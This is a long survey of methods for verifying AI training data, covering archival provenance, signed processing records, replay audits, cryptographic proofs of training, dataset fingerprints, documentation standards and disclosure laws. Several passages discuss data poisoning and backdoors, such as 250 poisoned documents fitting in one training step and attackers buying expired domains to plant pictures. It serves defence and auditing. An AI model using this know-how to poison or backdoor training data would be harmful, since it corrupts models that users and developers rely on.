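David Rosenthal, one of the designers of LOCKSS, thinks archives shouldn't depend on long-lived secrets. His blog post *Blockchain Solves Preservation!* (dshr, 2018) recommends either LOCKSS or a system that links hashes together, much as the Block design does, and needs only a little protected storage. Long-lived keys seem a smaller problem for training data, because most developers want to check a corpus within months or a few years of its release. The problem would be greater for someone investigating an old model.

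### The dispute over blockchains

A blockchain is a list of records that many computers store and extend together by an agreed procedure. ARCHANGEL, a research project on public archives, built a prototype that stores document digests on an Ethereum-based blockchain. Its designers object that people currently have to trust a single institution. They argue that corrupting a blockchain maintained by several national archives would take an "unprecedented level of collusion". The idea could also appeal to dataset users who trust neither the publisher nor the host.

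Rosenthal's main objection is that blockchains are secure only if the computers that maintain them are independent, and often they are not. In 2018, three groups controlled more than 60% of the computing power that secured Ethereum. Ethereum has since replaced that system, but its security still depends on control not becoming too concentrated. Rosenthal also doubts that archives with shrinking budgets would keep a private blockchain running, and points out that hashes alone can't replace a lost document. *New Recordkeeping on the Block* (Desai, 2018) assessed ARCHANGEL and a similar system and concluded that blockchains were not yet a viable long-term way to manage records.

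A second post, *Web Archives As Evidence* (dshr, 2018), considers what persuades a court. US appeals courts have accepted pages from the Wayback Machine because witnesses with personal knowledge explained how it works. In one case, the defence could also cross-examine the Internet Archive's office manager. Rosenthal thinks such a witness would be hard to find for a public blockchain, because nobody in particular runs it. A dataset publisher or the operator of an ordinary log could provide a witness.

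An archived web page can also produce a different hash each time it is loaded. For *Blockchain Can Not Be Used To Verify Replayed Archived Web Pages* (2018), Nelson, Weigle and colleagues loaded 16,627 pages from 17 web archives 35 times over 11 months. About 88% of the pages produced at least two different hashes, and 2,773 produced a different one every time. Archives add banners and rewrite links, and scripts in the pages can load different content on each visit. One archived US government page showed an eagle, then a tiger, then a mountain. A later check can therefore fail even if a blockchain has preserved the first hash.

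This result seems to conflict with that of Aturban and colleagues, whose 1,000 pages all matched. Those pages probably matched because the study hashed only the original HTML, not the pictures and scripts that make up the rest of a page. Nelson and colleagues agree that isolated files that never change, such as a single PDF, pose no difficulty. The WARC files of a crawl and the shards of a training set are such files, so the objection applies mainly to investigators who want to check how a disputed page looked.

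Rosenthal's criticisms apply more strongly to training data. A dataset normally has one publisher, who decides what belongs in each release, so a blockchain has no disagreement to settle. Aturban and colleagues make the same point about their chain of blocks, which needs no agreement procedure because a single authority creates it. A signed log with a few independent witnesses can reveal conflicting releases at much lower cost.

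## Following data through processing to the training run

Even if a publisher signs and logs every file of a crawl, the digests will not match the training data, because processing changes the bytes. For example, if a web page's only text is the word "hello", the tokeniser of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, replaces that word with the number 31373, which is stored as two bytes in a training shard. Connecting those two bytes to the crawl requires a record of the steps in between.

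### How archives record a conversion

Archives have the same problem on a smaller scale. When an old word-processor format is becoming unreadable, an archivist may convert the letters stored in it to PDF, and the digests of the new files have nothing in common with the old ones. Many archives describe such a conversion in PREMIS, the standard in which APTrust also logs its fixity checks. PREMIS has separate records for files ("objects"), for events, and for agents, which can be people, organisations or programs. For one converted letter, the event might look like this:

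| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Event type | Migration |
| Date and time | 14 March 2026, 10:22 UTC |
| Detail | Output as PDF/A, fonts embedded |
| Source object | letter-17.wpd |
| Outcome object | letter-17.pdf |
| Agents | Conversion program, version 7.2; the archivist who ran it |
| Outcome | Success |

The records of the two objects contain their digests, so a later archivist can check that both files are still the ones the event refers to. This doesn't show that the conversion was faithful, because both digests would still match if the program had dropped a footnote. To check the conversion, an archivist who has kept the original can run the program again or compare the two versions by eye.

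### One page through four steps

A training corpus needs the same kind of record for each processing step. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the data behind a small language model built to be fully auditable. One source is a set of web pages that a classifier scored for educational value. The team kept only pages that scored at least 3, about a quarter of the total. Suppose a developer puts a page about volcanoes through a similar process. In the table, A, B and C stand for digests.

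| Step | Input | Settings to record | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | WARC file A and the page's position in it | Digest of the program, its options | Text B |
| Filtering | Text B | Digest of the classifier, threshold of 3 | Score of 3.4, text B kept |
| Removal of duplicates | Text B and the Merkle root of all the documents compared | Method, overlap allowed, order of processing | No duplicate found, text B kept |
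| Tokenisation and packing | Text B | Digest of the tokeniser, separator, shuffling seed | 1,100 tokens at a stated position in shard C |

With these records, an investigator who finds a suspicious passage in shard C can trace it back to the captured page. The records also help expose added documents. If an intruder adds 250 documents to the corpus after extraction, no record will link them to a crawled page unless the intruder can forge the records too.

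Rejected pages need records as well, or a developer could drop inconvenient pages and claim the filter rejected them. The number of pages going into a step should equal the number kept plus the number rejected.

For the 2.14 billion pages of the August 2026 Common Crawl, two digests for each of the four steps would take up about 550 gigabytes, just under a tenth of the size of the extracted text. A developer could save space by writing one record for each file and publishing a Merkle root of the pages in it.

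Current proposals are less detailed. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers record the sources of a corpus, their licences, the filtering and deduplication policies, the resulting dataset versions, and who approved the training. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) adds digests of the datasets, the code versions, the software environment and the random seeds, all in a signed record tied to the model's digest. Such a record could show which dataset a developer claims to have used, but not whether the volcano page belongs in it.

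### Checking a step by running it again

An outside auditor can test the record of a processing step by repeating the step. This requires the exact input, code and settings, and a program that always produces the same output from the same input. For text extraction, the auditor can process a random sample of pages and compare the digests of the results with the recorded ones. The sample has to be as large as it would be for checking stored digests, but extracting text takes more computation than hashing it.

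Sampling works less well for duplicate removal. An auditor can easily check a rejected page if its record names the copy that the developer kept, but has to search the whole collection to confirm that a kept page has no duplicate. DCLM-Baseline, the largest source in Open-1B's data, was deduplicated with a Bloom filter, a compact record of text already processed. A Bloom filter occasionally flags new text as a duplicate, and which pages it rejects depends on the order in which they are processed. An auditor would therefore have to process everything again in the original order.

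Filters based on neural networks can give different results on different machines. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of addition can change the total. A program that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right typically gets 0.6000000000000001, but it gets 0.6 if it adds the last two numbers first. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of small units, and different models of processor split them differently. If the threshold is 3, a page that scores 3.0000001 on one machine might score 2.9999999 on another and be rejected. An auditor can allow for disagreements this close to the threshold if the developer has published the classifier.

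Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages, for example as textbook passages or as questions and answers. This synthetic rewriting is harder to check because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Even with a fixed seed, a rounding difference can change one word and then everything after it. If a company offered the model only as an online service and has since withdrawn it, nobody can repeat the step. The developer can still hash the new text immediately and record the source page, the instructions and the name of the model, but outsiders have to trust that record.

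Donaghy and colleagues solved a similar problem with random mixing. Their program uses three random number generators to choose the source of the next document, the order of the shards, and the order of documents within each shard. All three start from values computed from the published seed, 42. The program then joins the documents and cuts them into windows of 4,097 tokens. Anyone with the data can reconstruct the same windows in the same order, no matter how many processors they use.

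None of this helps if the developer keeps the code secret.

### A platform that runs the job and signs the record

A developer who won't publish code could let a third party run the training and vouch for it. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Ghent University. Users upload a dataset, a starting model and their settings, but they can't run their own code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and then hashes the inputs and outputs. It records the job in a signed bill of materials, a kind of parts list that software companies already use. Anyone with the platform's public key can verify the record and check a dataset against it. Because the hashing comes after training, the platform has to ensure that nothing alters its copy of the dataset in the meantime. Sentry avoids this gap by hashing the data as it loads.

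In tests on a single PC, Vandendriessche and colleagues trained models for between 5 and 100 passes through the data. Training took 13 to 231 seconds. Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds whatever the number of passes, which is 3% of the total time for the shortest run and 0.2% for the longest. The overhead might not stay this small for a web-scale corpus, because hashing time depends on the size of the files, and the timing tests varied the number of passes instead.

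The paper reports that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes, but its security evaluation only discusses possible attacks and gives no count of attacks tried or caught. A poisoned dataset in a valid format passes the platform's checks. The platform's record begins with the finished dataset, so it doesn't cover extraction and filtering unless somebody adds records of those steps.

So far the platform runs only classification and regression jobs in Google's TensorFlow software, so it cannot be used to train a large language model. Vandendriessche and colleagues accept this restriction because a user who could run arbitrary code might falsify the record.

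Every record also depends on one private key that belongs to the platform. Anyone who stole it, or a dishonest operator, could sign a convincing record of a training run that never happened. The paper suggests storing keys in special hardware and eventually giving each approved organisation its own key. Separate keys would limit the damage from a theft, but if developers controlled them, they could presumably sign false records about their own models, which the platform is supposed to prevent.

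### Replaying parts of the training run

Other researchers want to check the training itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines the problem of "proof-of-training-data", in which a developer has to convince an auditor that a stated dataset produced a given model. In the paper's scheme, the auditor receives the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take too much computation, so the scheme combines several tests that need less.

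They first make it hard to invent a false dataset afterwards. The developer hashes every item, joins the hashes together with a random number r, and hashes the result to get a seed s:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

Here H is a cryptographic hash function and ∘ means joining two values end to end. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of one document produces an unrelated order, which would no longer match the checkpoints.

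The auditor then looks for traces of the data in the checkpoints. Language models briefly overfit to text they have just been trained on, so they predict it unusually well. If the model's predictions for a document don't improve at the checkpoint after its supposed use, the developer may have skipped it. Testing 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the computation used for the original training. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the test could detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of a segment's data. Choi and colleagues also observed this overfitting in public models with up to a billion parameters.

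Additions are harder to find, because the auditor can't test documents nobody has disclosed. Large additions to a segment cause an unusual jump in the model's weights, and the auditor can confirm them by retraining that segment. Small additions don't stand out, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect inserted backdoors. Reruns on different hardware never match exactly, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences, and the effect of a few poisoned documents could fall within that tolerance.

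Donaghy and colleagues removed that tolerance by fixing the order of every addition in training, so that a step gives exactly the same bits on an NVIDIA graphics processor, an Apple chip or an ordinary CPU. They tested the method by training Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. They hashed the model's state at each of the 80,957 training steps and released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. An outsider can replay any step and compare the result with the published hash.

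Exact replay made training about five times slower than with optimised standard software, and hashing added roughly six seconds to a step that typically took 28. Exact replay also relies on RepOps, a proprietary library from Gensyn, the company that built the model.

No single volunteer could replay the whole run on a home computer, so Donaghy and colleagues want many people to check a few steps each. Unless they cover every step, they could miss a small attack. An ordinary Open-1B step uses 4.7 million tokens, so all 250 poisoned documents from the experiments by Souly and colleagues would fit into one step. A check of a random 1% of steps would miss that step 99 times out of 100. It is unclear whether the backdoor would work as well if all the documents were in one step.

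The audit also starts from corpora that other groups had already extracted and filtered. Poison in those corpora would replay perfectly.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces computation by replaying only a random selection of updates. A program on the trainer's machine replays them and keeps a signed record of every update, including a hash of the data and a compact value computed from the weights. The program increased training time by at most 19% for a model with 2.02 billion parameters. If the training data is open, a verifier can confirm either that a document was used or that it was not.

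The fast version assumes that the trainer can't copy or modify the signing program, which runs on the trainer's own computer. The program's code is deliberately hard to read, but cryptographers have repeatedly broken programs that try to hide keys this way, so relying on such a program against a large company would be risky. Liu and Sharma also describe a slower version based on cryptographic proofs.

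In any scheme with random checks, the trainer must commit to the complete record before learning which parts the auditor will replay. Otherwise the trainer could do honest work only on those parts. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with outsourced fine-tuning, puts the commitment first.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation followed stated rules without revealing the private data it used. A customer could use one to check how a company trained a model without seeing the dataset or repeating the training.

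*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies this to fine-tuning. The developer publishes a Merkle root of the examples and a hash of the starting model. For each training step, a program proves that the examples belong to the committed dataset and that the model's weights changed as the declared method requires. It then combines these proofs into one proof of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can verify in under 0.2 seconds.

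The method is practical only because it uses LoRA, a common technique that freezes the model's original weights and trains small extra matrices beside them. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a LoRA of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the layer itself. On a server with several large graphics processors, proving one step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. The proofs also require simplified arithmetic, which made the model's predictions slightly worse, raising perplexity by 2% to 3%. The paper doesn't name the model or give its size, so it is hard to tell how much more computation a larger one would need.

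Proving a pretraining run is still far from practical. In the standard setup, a step covers at most 64 texts of 2,048 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens. By a rough calculation, proving Open-1B's training on 400 billion tokens at 16.8 seconds a step would take the server 1.6 years. Even then, the proof would cover only changes to small adapters, whereas pretraining changes every weight. Proving different steps in parallel on several servers would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

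Proofs that cover all the weights are much slower. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 80,957 steps would take 2.3 years, and the training steps of a language model are far larger.

Liang and colleagues therefore prove a finished model's performance instead. The developer commits to the model, the auditor chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof can confirm a claim about performance, but it doesn't show which data produced the model.

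A proof covers only the rules its designers encoded. Akgül and colleagues include a digest of the preprocessing code with each example, but their proof covers fine-tuning, not preprocessing. The proof therefore still passes if a developer names one filter and runs another.

### Comparing datasets by their fingerprints

Sometimes an investigator only wants to know whether two companies used similar data. Merkle roots can't show this, because two datasets that differ in one item have unrelated roots. *Datasig* (2025) describes a tool that the security company Trail of Bits released for such comparisons. The tool reduces a dataset to a fingerprint of 400 numbers, which others can compare without seeing the data.

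The tool first hashes each item. It then applies 400 different functions to all the hashes and keeps the smallest result from each function. If two datasets share most of their items, the same item will often produce the smallest result in both. The fraction of the 400 results that match estimates the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both datasets. If 300 results match, the estimated similarity is 75%.

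Trail of Bits tested this on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of handwritten digits. The fingerprint estimated the similarity between the 60,000 training pictures and half of them at 52.5%, when the true figure was 50%. The expected error is under five percentage points, and longer fingerprints would reduce it. Trail of Bits' *Dataset fingerprinting library* page describes the software as a proof of concept.

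An error of a few points doesn't matter for telling whether two corpora are nearly the same or almost unrelated, but it makes the method useless for finding a small attack. If an intruder replaced 250 of the 2.14 billion pages in the August crawl, the chance that even one of the 400 numbers changed would be only about one in 11,000. A small dataset inside a large one is also nearly impossible to detect. A million stolen articles in a corpus of a billion documents would give a similarity of 0.1%, far below the error.

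Low similarity can be misleading too, because the tool counts two items as the same only if they are identical. Fingerprints of LAION-400M copies downloaded in November 2021 and April 2022 would show a similarity of only about 40%, even if most of the changes came from websites resizing the same pictures. And since the owner of a dataset computes its fingerprint, a dishonest company could publish the fingerprint of a dataset it never used for training.

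## What current dataset documentation records and leaves out

Few developers publish records that link their training data to its sources step by step. Most datasets instead come with documentation, ranging from a few paragraphs on a web page to a structured file that programs can read. This documentation is mainly meant to help people choose a suitable dataset and use it lawfully, and its usefulness for detecting tampering varies widely.

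Suppose an intruder replaces 250 documents in a dataset a month after its release. People can use the documentation to detect the replacement only if it identifies the exact bytes of the dataset. Once an investigation begins, it also matters whether the documentation names the source of each item and records each change, and whether an outsider can check any of this information.

### Datasheets, data cards and audits

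Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. The dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and who will maintain it. One question partly addresses the problem of distributed datasets. If the dataset relies on outside resources such as websites, its creators should say whether anyone guarantees that these will stay the same, and whether a complete archived copy exists. Users would learn about expired domains from an honest answer, but it wouldn't help them recognise a replaced picture, and none of the other questions is about digests either.

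Data cards, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, are shorter and more structured. Hugging Face shows a similar card on each dataset's page. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports that the data cards in its collection cover technical matters such as structure and data collection fairly thoroughly, but have much less on privacy, legal questions and limitations. Even a thorough card usually describes the dataset as a whole in prose, so a reader may learn that the creators removed duplicates and toxic pages but not which ones.

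The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and legal experts, documents datasets that other people made. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), traced the sources and licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections for fine-tuning. The group also released a tool that generates a "data provenance card" for the datasets a user selects. Since the auditors worked largely from public records, others can repeat their research. The audit records sources only for whole datasets, so it may show that a dataset draws on Wikipedia but not which version of which article an example came from.

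### Croissant

The industry consortium MLCommons maintains Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of datasets now have Croissant descriptions, most of which originate from uploads to sites such as Hugging Face or Kaggle. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires a Croissant file with every new dataset. Its hosting rules require authors who host their own data to generate and upload the file themselves.

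A Croissant file can list each of the dataset's files with its address and SHA-256 digest. For a text file containing only "hello", the entry would look like this, with the digest shortened:

```
"@type": "cr:FileObject",
"name": "page1.txt",
"contentUrl": "https://example.org/page1.txt",
"encodingFormat": "text/plain",
"sha256": "2cf24dba…938b9824"
```

Croissant's entry for a file is essentially a line from a BagIt manifest with a web address added, but BagIt requires a digest for every file and Croissant makes it optional. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) "strongly" recommends digests for datasets with version numbers, but version numbers are also optional.

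A Croissant file can also describe many files at once with a pattern such as \*.jpg. If an intruder adds 250 pictures to an archive, the new files will match the pattern, and only a digest of the archive will reveal them. For a distributed dataset, the digest would normally cover the list of addresses, not the pictures. The specification's main example includes a hash for each picture, but a program reads it from the picture's file name, so replacing a picture without changing its name would leave the hash unchanged.

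Several sample values in the specification's sha256 fields have only 32 or 40 characters, but a SHA-256 digest has 64. These values are illustrations, but a program that compared them with real digests would reject every file.

Croissant lets publishers mark continually growing datasets as "live". MLCommons advises against giving a digest for any file that is still changing, because an outdated digest would make programs report an error. Its example is a collection of stock prices with one file per year. In 2023, the files for 2000 to 2022 should have digests, and the 2023 file should get one when the year ends. If an intruder altered the January 2023 prices that June, there would be no digest to check them against, and the digest computed in 2024 would cover the altered prices. A second example avoids most of this problem by putting each day's prices in a separate file, which can have a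 digest once the day ends.

Version 1.1, from January 2026, added what MLCommons (2026) calls "machine-actionable provenance for complete data lineage". Publishers can now record where a dataset, a file or even a single label came from. If a labelling contractor turned out to have poisoned a dataset, these records would help the dataset's owner find every label the contractor had supplied. One example in the specification records that a dataset called ImageNet-C derives from ImageNet, and another records that a file came from an October 2023 web crawl by Common Crawl. But neither example includes a digest of the source, so a reader can't tell which copy the publisher used.

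Like a BagIt manifest, an unsigned Croissant file stored beside the data gives no protection against an intruder who can change both.

### Bills of materials

The two main formats for bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models and datasets as well as software. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, includes a profile for datasets. The profile covers a dataset's origins, suppliers, collection, preprocessing, size, intended uses and known biases, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), which describes how a working group developed it.

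*TAIBOM* (2025) is more critical of SPDX, which it says can store a dataset's checksums but treats data as static external files and doesn't track provenance. CycloneDX can also store hashes and links for a dataset, but according to the paper it can't express how datasets relate to one another or whether a developer used one for training or testing. Both papers promote their own schemes, which may explain some of their disagreement over SPDX. A third comparison, *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025), also rates SPDX above CycloneDX, but it mainly covers security information about models.

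TAIBOM's own format would put a hash, the source address, the time of access and the licence in one signed record linked to the training configuration. This would suit distributed datasets well, but the scheme is much less established than the other two.

The table compares the main forms of documentation:

| Documentation | Exact bytes | Source of each item | Each change | What an outsider can check |
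|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets and data cards | No | Usually only for the whole dataset | General description | Very little |
| Data Provenance Initiative | No | For each dataset in a collection | Links to earlier datasets | Sources and licences, by repeating the research |
| Croissant 1.1 | Optional digest for each file | Optional, down to single values | Optional version number and processing steps | The bytes, if there are digests |
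| SPDX 3.0 | Optional digest | Origins and suppliers of the dataset | General description of preprocessing | The bytes, if there are digests |
| CycloneDX | Optional digest | Links to outside sources | Mainly a version number | The bytes, if there are digests |

None of these formats requires records that link a passage in a training shard to the captured page it came from. A bill of materials is stronger evidence when the system that trains the model produces and signs it, as in the AIBoMGen prototype.

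### How often publishers fill in the fields

Researchers have studied the licence field more than any other part of dataset documentation. *The Data Provenance Initiative* reports that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets it audited and had licence error rates above 50%. The group's later audit of almost 4,000 text, speech and video datasets found that fewer than a third had restrictive licences, although over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restrict commercial use. Information about the original sources evidently gets lost as people combine and republish data.

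Research papers are no more reliable. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) extracted Croissant fields from 602 papers that introduce datasets. Only 24% of the 102 papers checked by people and 19% of the 500 labelled only by a language model included a licence. The licence may still appear on the dataset's web page, which the study deliberately ignored. Fewer than a quarter of the papers included the date the data was collected. Without that date, an investigator working with a dataset of web addresses can't look for archived copies from the right time.

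Even a correct licence label can be hard to verify. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,015 Hugging Face datasets with permissive labels such as MIT or Apache 2.0. Only 3.5% contained the full text of the licence, and 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the models trained on datasets that had both, only 28% preserved the notice.

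The same researchers collected 12,514 different dataset names from the documentation of about 152,000 models, and could match only 10,193 of them to a dataset on Hugging Face. Nearly one name in five had no match, perhaps because it was incomplete or the dataset was no longer available. Many models have documentation that names no dataset. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to produce CycloneDX files for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Only 39% of the files named a dataset. Almost all had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

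Nobody seems to have measured how often documentation omits the version of a dataset. The nearest evidence concerns models. In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) asked experts to check 200 records of models adapted from earlier ones. The evidence was enough to identify a single parent model in 56 cases and the model family in 158. If dataset records are similar, an investigator could often establish that a developer used some version of C4, but not which one.

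There also appears to be no large count of how often Croissant files contain real checksums. The benchmark by Arda and colleagues leaves out checksums and versions. Al Attrach and colleagues uploaded seven datasets to Hugging Face and Kaggle and examined the Croissant files the sites generated. Hugging Face's files had a placeholder link where the checksums should be, and Kaggle's had one MD5 value for each whole archive. A survey that checked only whether fields were filled could count the placeholder as a checksum. Hugging Face already has a SHA-256 digest for every large file it hosts, so it could presumably add the real values easily.

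Seven datasets are a small sample, and the researchers were comparing the two sites with their own tool, Croissant Baker. It runs on the publisher's computer and hashes every file before upload. On a laptop, it described a 9.9-gigabyte hospital database in 13 seconds. The researchers also removed one file, renamed another and renamed a column, and an automatic check of the Croissant file detected all three changes. That check would have caught the change from "gender" to "sex" in the veterans' dataset. They don't report testing whether they could detect a changed number when the structure stayed the same, which would have required comparing digests.

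### What developers must disclose and what agencies advise

The European Union and California both require developers to publish information about their training data, but neither requires them to publish anything that would let an outsider verify that information.

In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, providers must name large public datasets, describe their own web crawling, including when it took place, and list the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

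The template does not require digests. If a provider names a public dataset and links to it, readers still cannot tell which version the provider downloaded or whether any of it has changed. According to the Act's preamble, the EU's AI Office should monitor whether providers fulfil the duty without checking the data work by work for copyright compliance. Providers must keep more detailed technical documentation, covering where the data came from and how they selected it, but they only have to show this to the authorities on request.

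California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to the public since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points and the period of collection. They must also disclose whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they cleaned or modified it. A developer could arguably comply by naming "publicly available web pages" as a source. The law does not require digests or an independent audit.

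The most specific official text on integrity is non-binding guidance on AI data security. The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published it in May 2025 with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend checking data with cryptographic hashes during storage and transfer, signing revisions, and recording the data's history in a signed, append-only ledger. They also discuss the attack in which someone buys expired domains, and advise curators to attach a hash to all the raw data a dataset refers to. This guidance is much closer to archival practice than either law.

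Developers often object that detailed disclosure would reveal trade secrets. This is a reasonable objection to publishing a full list of documents, but a weak one to publishing a Merkle root of the corpus, which reveals practically nothing about the text. If a summary included the root, a regulator who later obtained the data could confirm that the developer had not changed it since publishing the summary, but not that the developer had trained the model on it.

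### What archivists mean by provenance

Some archival scholars think engineers define provenance too narrowly. Since the nineteenth century, archivists have generally kept the records of one creator together, in their original order and separate from those of others, because a letter is easier to understand next to the letters it answers. By contrast, the makers of a web corpus take pages from millions of creators, separate them from their sites and shuffle them.

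Archivists have also broadened their idea of provenance over time. The Canadian scholar Tom Nesmith discusses a journal that the fur trader Johann Steinbruck wrote on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. In Nesmith's view, the journal's provenance includes the Aboriginal communities who already wrote on birchbark, Steinbruck's marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the family who kept the journal and the editors who published it in 1999. A digest of the scanned pages would not contain any of this history.

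Appraisal, the archivist's decision about what to keep, is probably the most useful part of this tradition for training data. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues apply the idea to filtering pretraining data. The creators of C4, for example, removed every page that contained a word from a blocklist. Jesse Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that this filter removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities. Every copy of C4 could match its digest and still have this gap, and only someone who knew how the creators selected the pages would know to look for it.

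Tonkin and Tourte point out in *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems* that machine learning usually treats a dataset in isolation from its original setting, so later users depend on whatever its collectors wrote down. Sometimes even the developer's own staff don't know the sources. When a journalist asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, whether the company had trained its video generator on YouTube, she answered, "I'm actually not sure about that". Tonkin and Tourte advise organisations that lack such information to count that against a model when deciding whether to keep or reuse it.

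Even with a documentation standard, somebody has to produce this knowledge by interviewing the collectors, reading samples of the data and explaining the choices behind it. Archives pay people to do this skilled work. The low rates of completed fields suggest that few dataset publishers do the same.

Security researchers can argue that recording a dataset's context doesn't expose tampering unless something also identifies the exact data. If an intruder replaced 250 pages of a carefully documented corpus, every statement about who collected it, why and how would still be true. The replacement pages would also benefit from the corpus's good reputation.

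This reply is right about changes to a stored dataset, but context can expose some forgeries that digests can't. In 1440 the scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that the Donation of Constantine, supposedly a fourth-century document, was a fake, partly by pointing out that its Latin came from a later period. A digest recorded before then would only have confirmed that the forgery was unchanged. But nobody can read two billion web pages as closely as Valla read one document, so an investigator needs digests to find the few pages that have changed, and can then use context to work out what happened to them.

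## When data changes for harmless or lawful reasons

An investigator can use digests to narrow a search to a few suspicious items only if few items have changed. But site owners constantly recompress pictures, resize them for new layouts or replace them with sharper versions. Dataset publishers also have to delete items, for example after a copyright complaint.

### How many pictures still match

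Carlini and colleagues measured the problem on Conceptual Captions (CC-3M), a list of 3.3 million image URLs with captions. They downloaded the images again in 2023 and compared their hashes with those of the originals, downloaded in 2018. Of the 2.9 million images still online, 1.8 million (62%) had a different hash.

Carlini and colleagues couldn't repeat this test on LAION-400M because nobody had saved the original files. The dataset's makers had saved only CLIP embeddings, rows of numbers that a CLIP model computes from each picture. Similar pictures have similar embeddings. The researchers computed new embeddings from their own downloads and counted a picture as modified if the similarity between its new and original embeddings was below 0.99, where 1 means identical. They counted 175 million modified pictures in April 2022 and 183 million in August. The domains they checked included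 the 700 with the most modified pictures, and none appeared malicious.

The second count is only 8 million higher than the first. If pictures had kept changing as fast as they apparently did in the first five months, it would have been about 80 million higher by August. Some of the 175 million may therefore reflect differences in how the two groups processed the pictures. The CC-3M result is more reliable because it comes from comparing the files themselves.

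### Hundreds of false alarms for each planted picture

In 2022, $1,000 would have bought expired domains hosting 0.08% of CC-3M, or about 2,600 pictures. Suppose an attacker buys those domains and replaces all 2,600 pictures, and someone downloading the dataset then compares every picture with its 2018 hash. The check catches every planted picture but also rejects 1.8 million harmless ones, so only about 0.15% of the rejected pictures are malicious.

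The check works perfectly here, but harmless changes are much more common than attacks. A mismatch would be more likely malicious than harmless only if fewer than about 0.09% of the online pictures had changed for harmless reasons, and the actual figure was 62%. By comparison, disk errors might damage about 18 of the 100,000 files (0.018%) in a stored copy of the August 2026 Common Crawl.

The downloader has three ways to deal with the mismatches:

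| Treatment of mismatches | Pictures used for training | Planted pictures among them | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 1.1 million | None | None |
| Quarantine and investigate | 1.1 million at first, up to 2.9 million later | Any that the investigation misses | Potentially a lot |
| Accept | 2.9 million | About 2,600 | None |

Discarding is the safest choice, but it removes two thirds of the original dataset, and the loss grows as more pictures change. It may also skew what remains, since pictures on neglected websites probably change less often than those on busy ones. The loss might not matter to a developer with billions of addresses and limited computing power, but it could be serious for someone who needs a particular set of pictures to repeat an old experiment.

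Accepting every changed file keeps the most data but gives up the protection of fixity checks. In the LAION-400M experiment, 1,000 planted images were enough for an attack on a dataset of about 400 million.

Quarantine is practical only with a quick way to sort the mismatches. Looking at each of 1.8 million pictures for five seconds would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and a reviewer might not recognise a poisoned picture anyway. The search for real attacks by Carlini and colleagues suggests a better method. Among CC-3M domains with more than ten pictures, checking exact hashes and ownership records left only three candidates. One was the speculator's domain, and the owners of the other two had merely let their registrations lapse for a while and re-encoded their pictures.

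This approach reduces a huge list of mismatches to a few domains that a person can investigate. But it would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying it, or who used only domains with very few pictures.

### Hashes that tolerate small changes

A perceptual hash is designed to stay the same, or nearly the same, when a picture changes slightly. One of the simplest, aHash, shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares, calculates their average brightness, and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. Real versions typically use 64 squares, but four are enough to show how it works:

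| Picture | Brightness of the squares | Average | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 40, 180, 60 | 120 | 1010 |
| Re-encoded copy | 198, 43, 181, 58 | 120 | 1010 |
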